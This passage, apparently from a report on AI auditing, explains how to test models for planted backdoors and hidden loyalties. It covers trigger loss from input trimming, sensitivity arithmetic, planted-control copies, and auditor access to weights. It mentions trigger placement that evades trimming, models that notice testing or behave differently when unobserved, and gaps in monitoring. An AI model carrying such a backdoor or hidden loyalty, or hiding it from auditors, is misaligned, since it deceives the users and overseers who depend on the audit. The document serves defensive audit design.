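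Even a known trigger may fail to reach the model, because chat software often removes old messages or cuts long inputs first. A 2026 test used 916,200 simulated inputs, half of them with a harmless marker string in place of a trigger, and checked whether the marker remained in the final text. When the software kept only the end of an over-long input, 21% of markers at the start remained. When it kept only recent messages, 33% of markers at the start and 55% of those in the middle remained. The input limits were at most 2,048 tokens, far below what current models accept, so a short chat today would lose nothing. Long agent runs could still lose a trigger because software often trims or summarises them.

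Calculations of an audit's sensitivity should therefore include the share of triggers that reach the model. Suppose 21% of triggers reach it, the model responds to 80% of those, and the judge detects 90% of the responses. The audit then catches about 15% of attempts, and most of the failures occur because the trigger never reached the model. Auditors can check delivery by logging the exact tokens the model receives. If the software that trims inputs during the audit also does so in real use, it may block some triggers there too, but an attacker could put the trigger where it won't be trimmed.

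The training method strongly affects detection, so the developer should also plant the behaviours using several training methods, and the auditors should report the detection rate for each. When a behaviour's origin is unknown, the lowest rate is the safest to use.

Finally, the auditors should name the behaviours that their null result covers, which are the kinds planted in the controls.

### A weak audit statement and a better one

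A typical weak statement might read:

> We tested the model extensively for backdoors and hidden objectives and found no evidence of either.

A reader can't tell what the auditors looked for or how likely they were to find it. A better version, with invented figures, might read:

> We looked for loyalties to a large company that affect the model's advice about that company. For ten days we had chat access, the full chain of thought and control of the prompt format, but no access to the weights. We did not flag the released model. We ran the same audit on 80 copies without knowing which ones had a planted loyalty. We flagged 17 of 20 copies that learned it from documents, 9 of 20 that learned it from conversations, and 2 of 40 clean copies. We confirmed from logs that every copy received the relevant company names. The released model mentioned being tested in 12% of runs. We did not test for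 fixed-phrase triggers, for loyalties to governments or individuals, or for behaviour that appears only when the model is confident that nobody is testing it.

The second statement sounds less reassuring, but a reader can use it to update an estimate. The null result lowers a 10% chance of such a loyalty to 1.7% if the loyalty resembles those learned from documents, and to 6.0% if it resembles those learned from conversations. Because each group had only twenty copies, the true detection rate for the conversation group could be as low as about 23%, in which case the chance would fall only to 8.3%. For the behaviours in the previous paragraph, the null result leaves the original estimate roughly unchanged.

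### Who gets which access

A statement like this requires cooperation from the developer, since outside auditors can't make copies of a model they don't have. At present, their access varies even within one system card. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought but not Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of testing with that of the older GPT-5.5. AISI found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing in long simulated hacking runs, and it did not have time to finish testing how well monitors work when Astra acts as an agent.

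Developers have serious security reasons for restricting access to weights. A thief with the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards, and every copy held by an outsider is another that could be stolen. OpenAI encrypts Astra's saved weights and tightly restricts access to them, partly because the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them. Someone with permission to fine-tune the official copy could also plant the kind of flaw that auditors look for.

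These reasons apply mainly to handing over the weights, and auditors can do a lot without holding them. Casper and colleagues proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as letting auditors run white-box tools through a restricted interface or work at a secure site. Jane Street's contest used such an interface. For the July incident, AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers at each organisation read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. They also shared the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator, for its own review.

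When auditors work through a restricted interface, the developer controls what they see. It could, for instance, give them a different model from the one it releases. Auditors would need a way to verify that the two match, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights that an independent party checks.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' security and private firms try to poison frontier models. They also want voluntary security standards from the standards agency NIST, a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats, and new research programmes on detecting subverted models. The poisoning exercises could also serve as positive controls if the organisers gave the poisoned models to auditors who didn't know what had been planted. That would test audits on frontier models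 rather than on the small open models used in most of the research.

Outside audits are about to become more common. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first contracts may be signed before those standards exist. The auditors could ask in these contracts for planted and clean copies of each model. The developer could host the copies on its own servers, while a third party keeps the list of which copies are planted.
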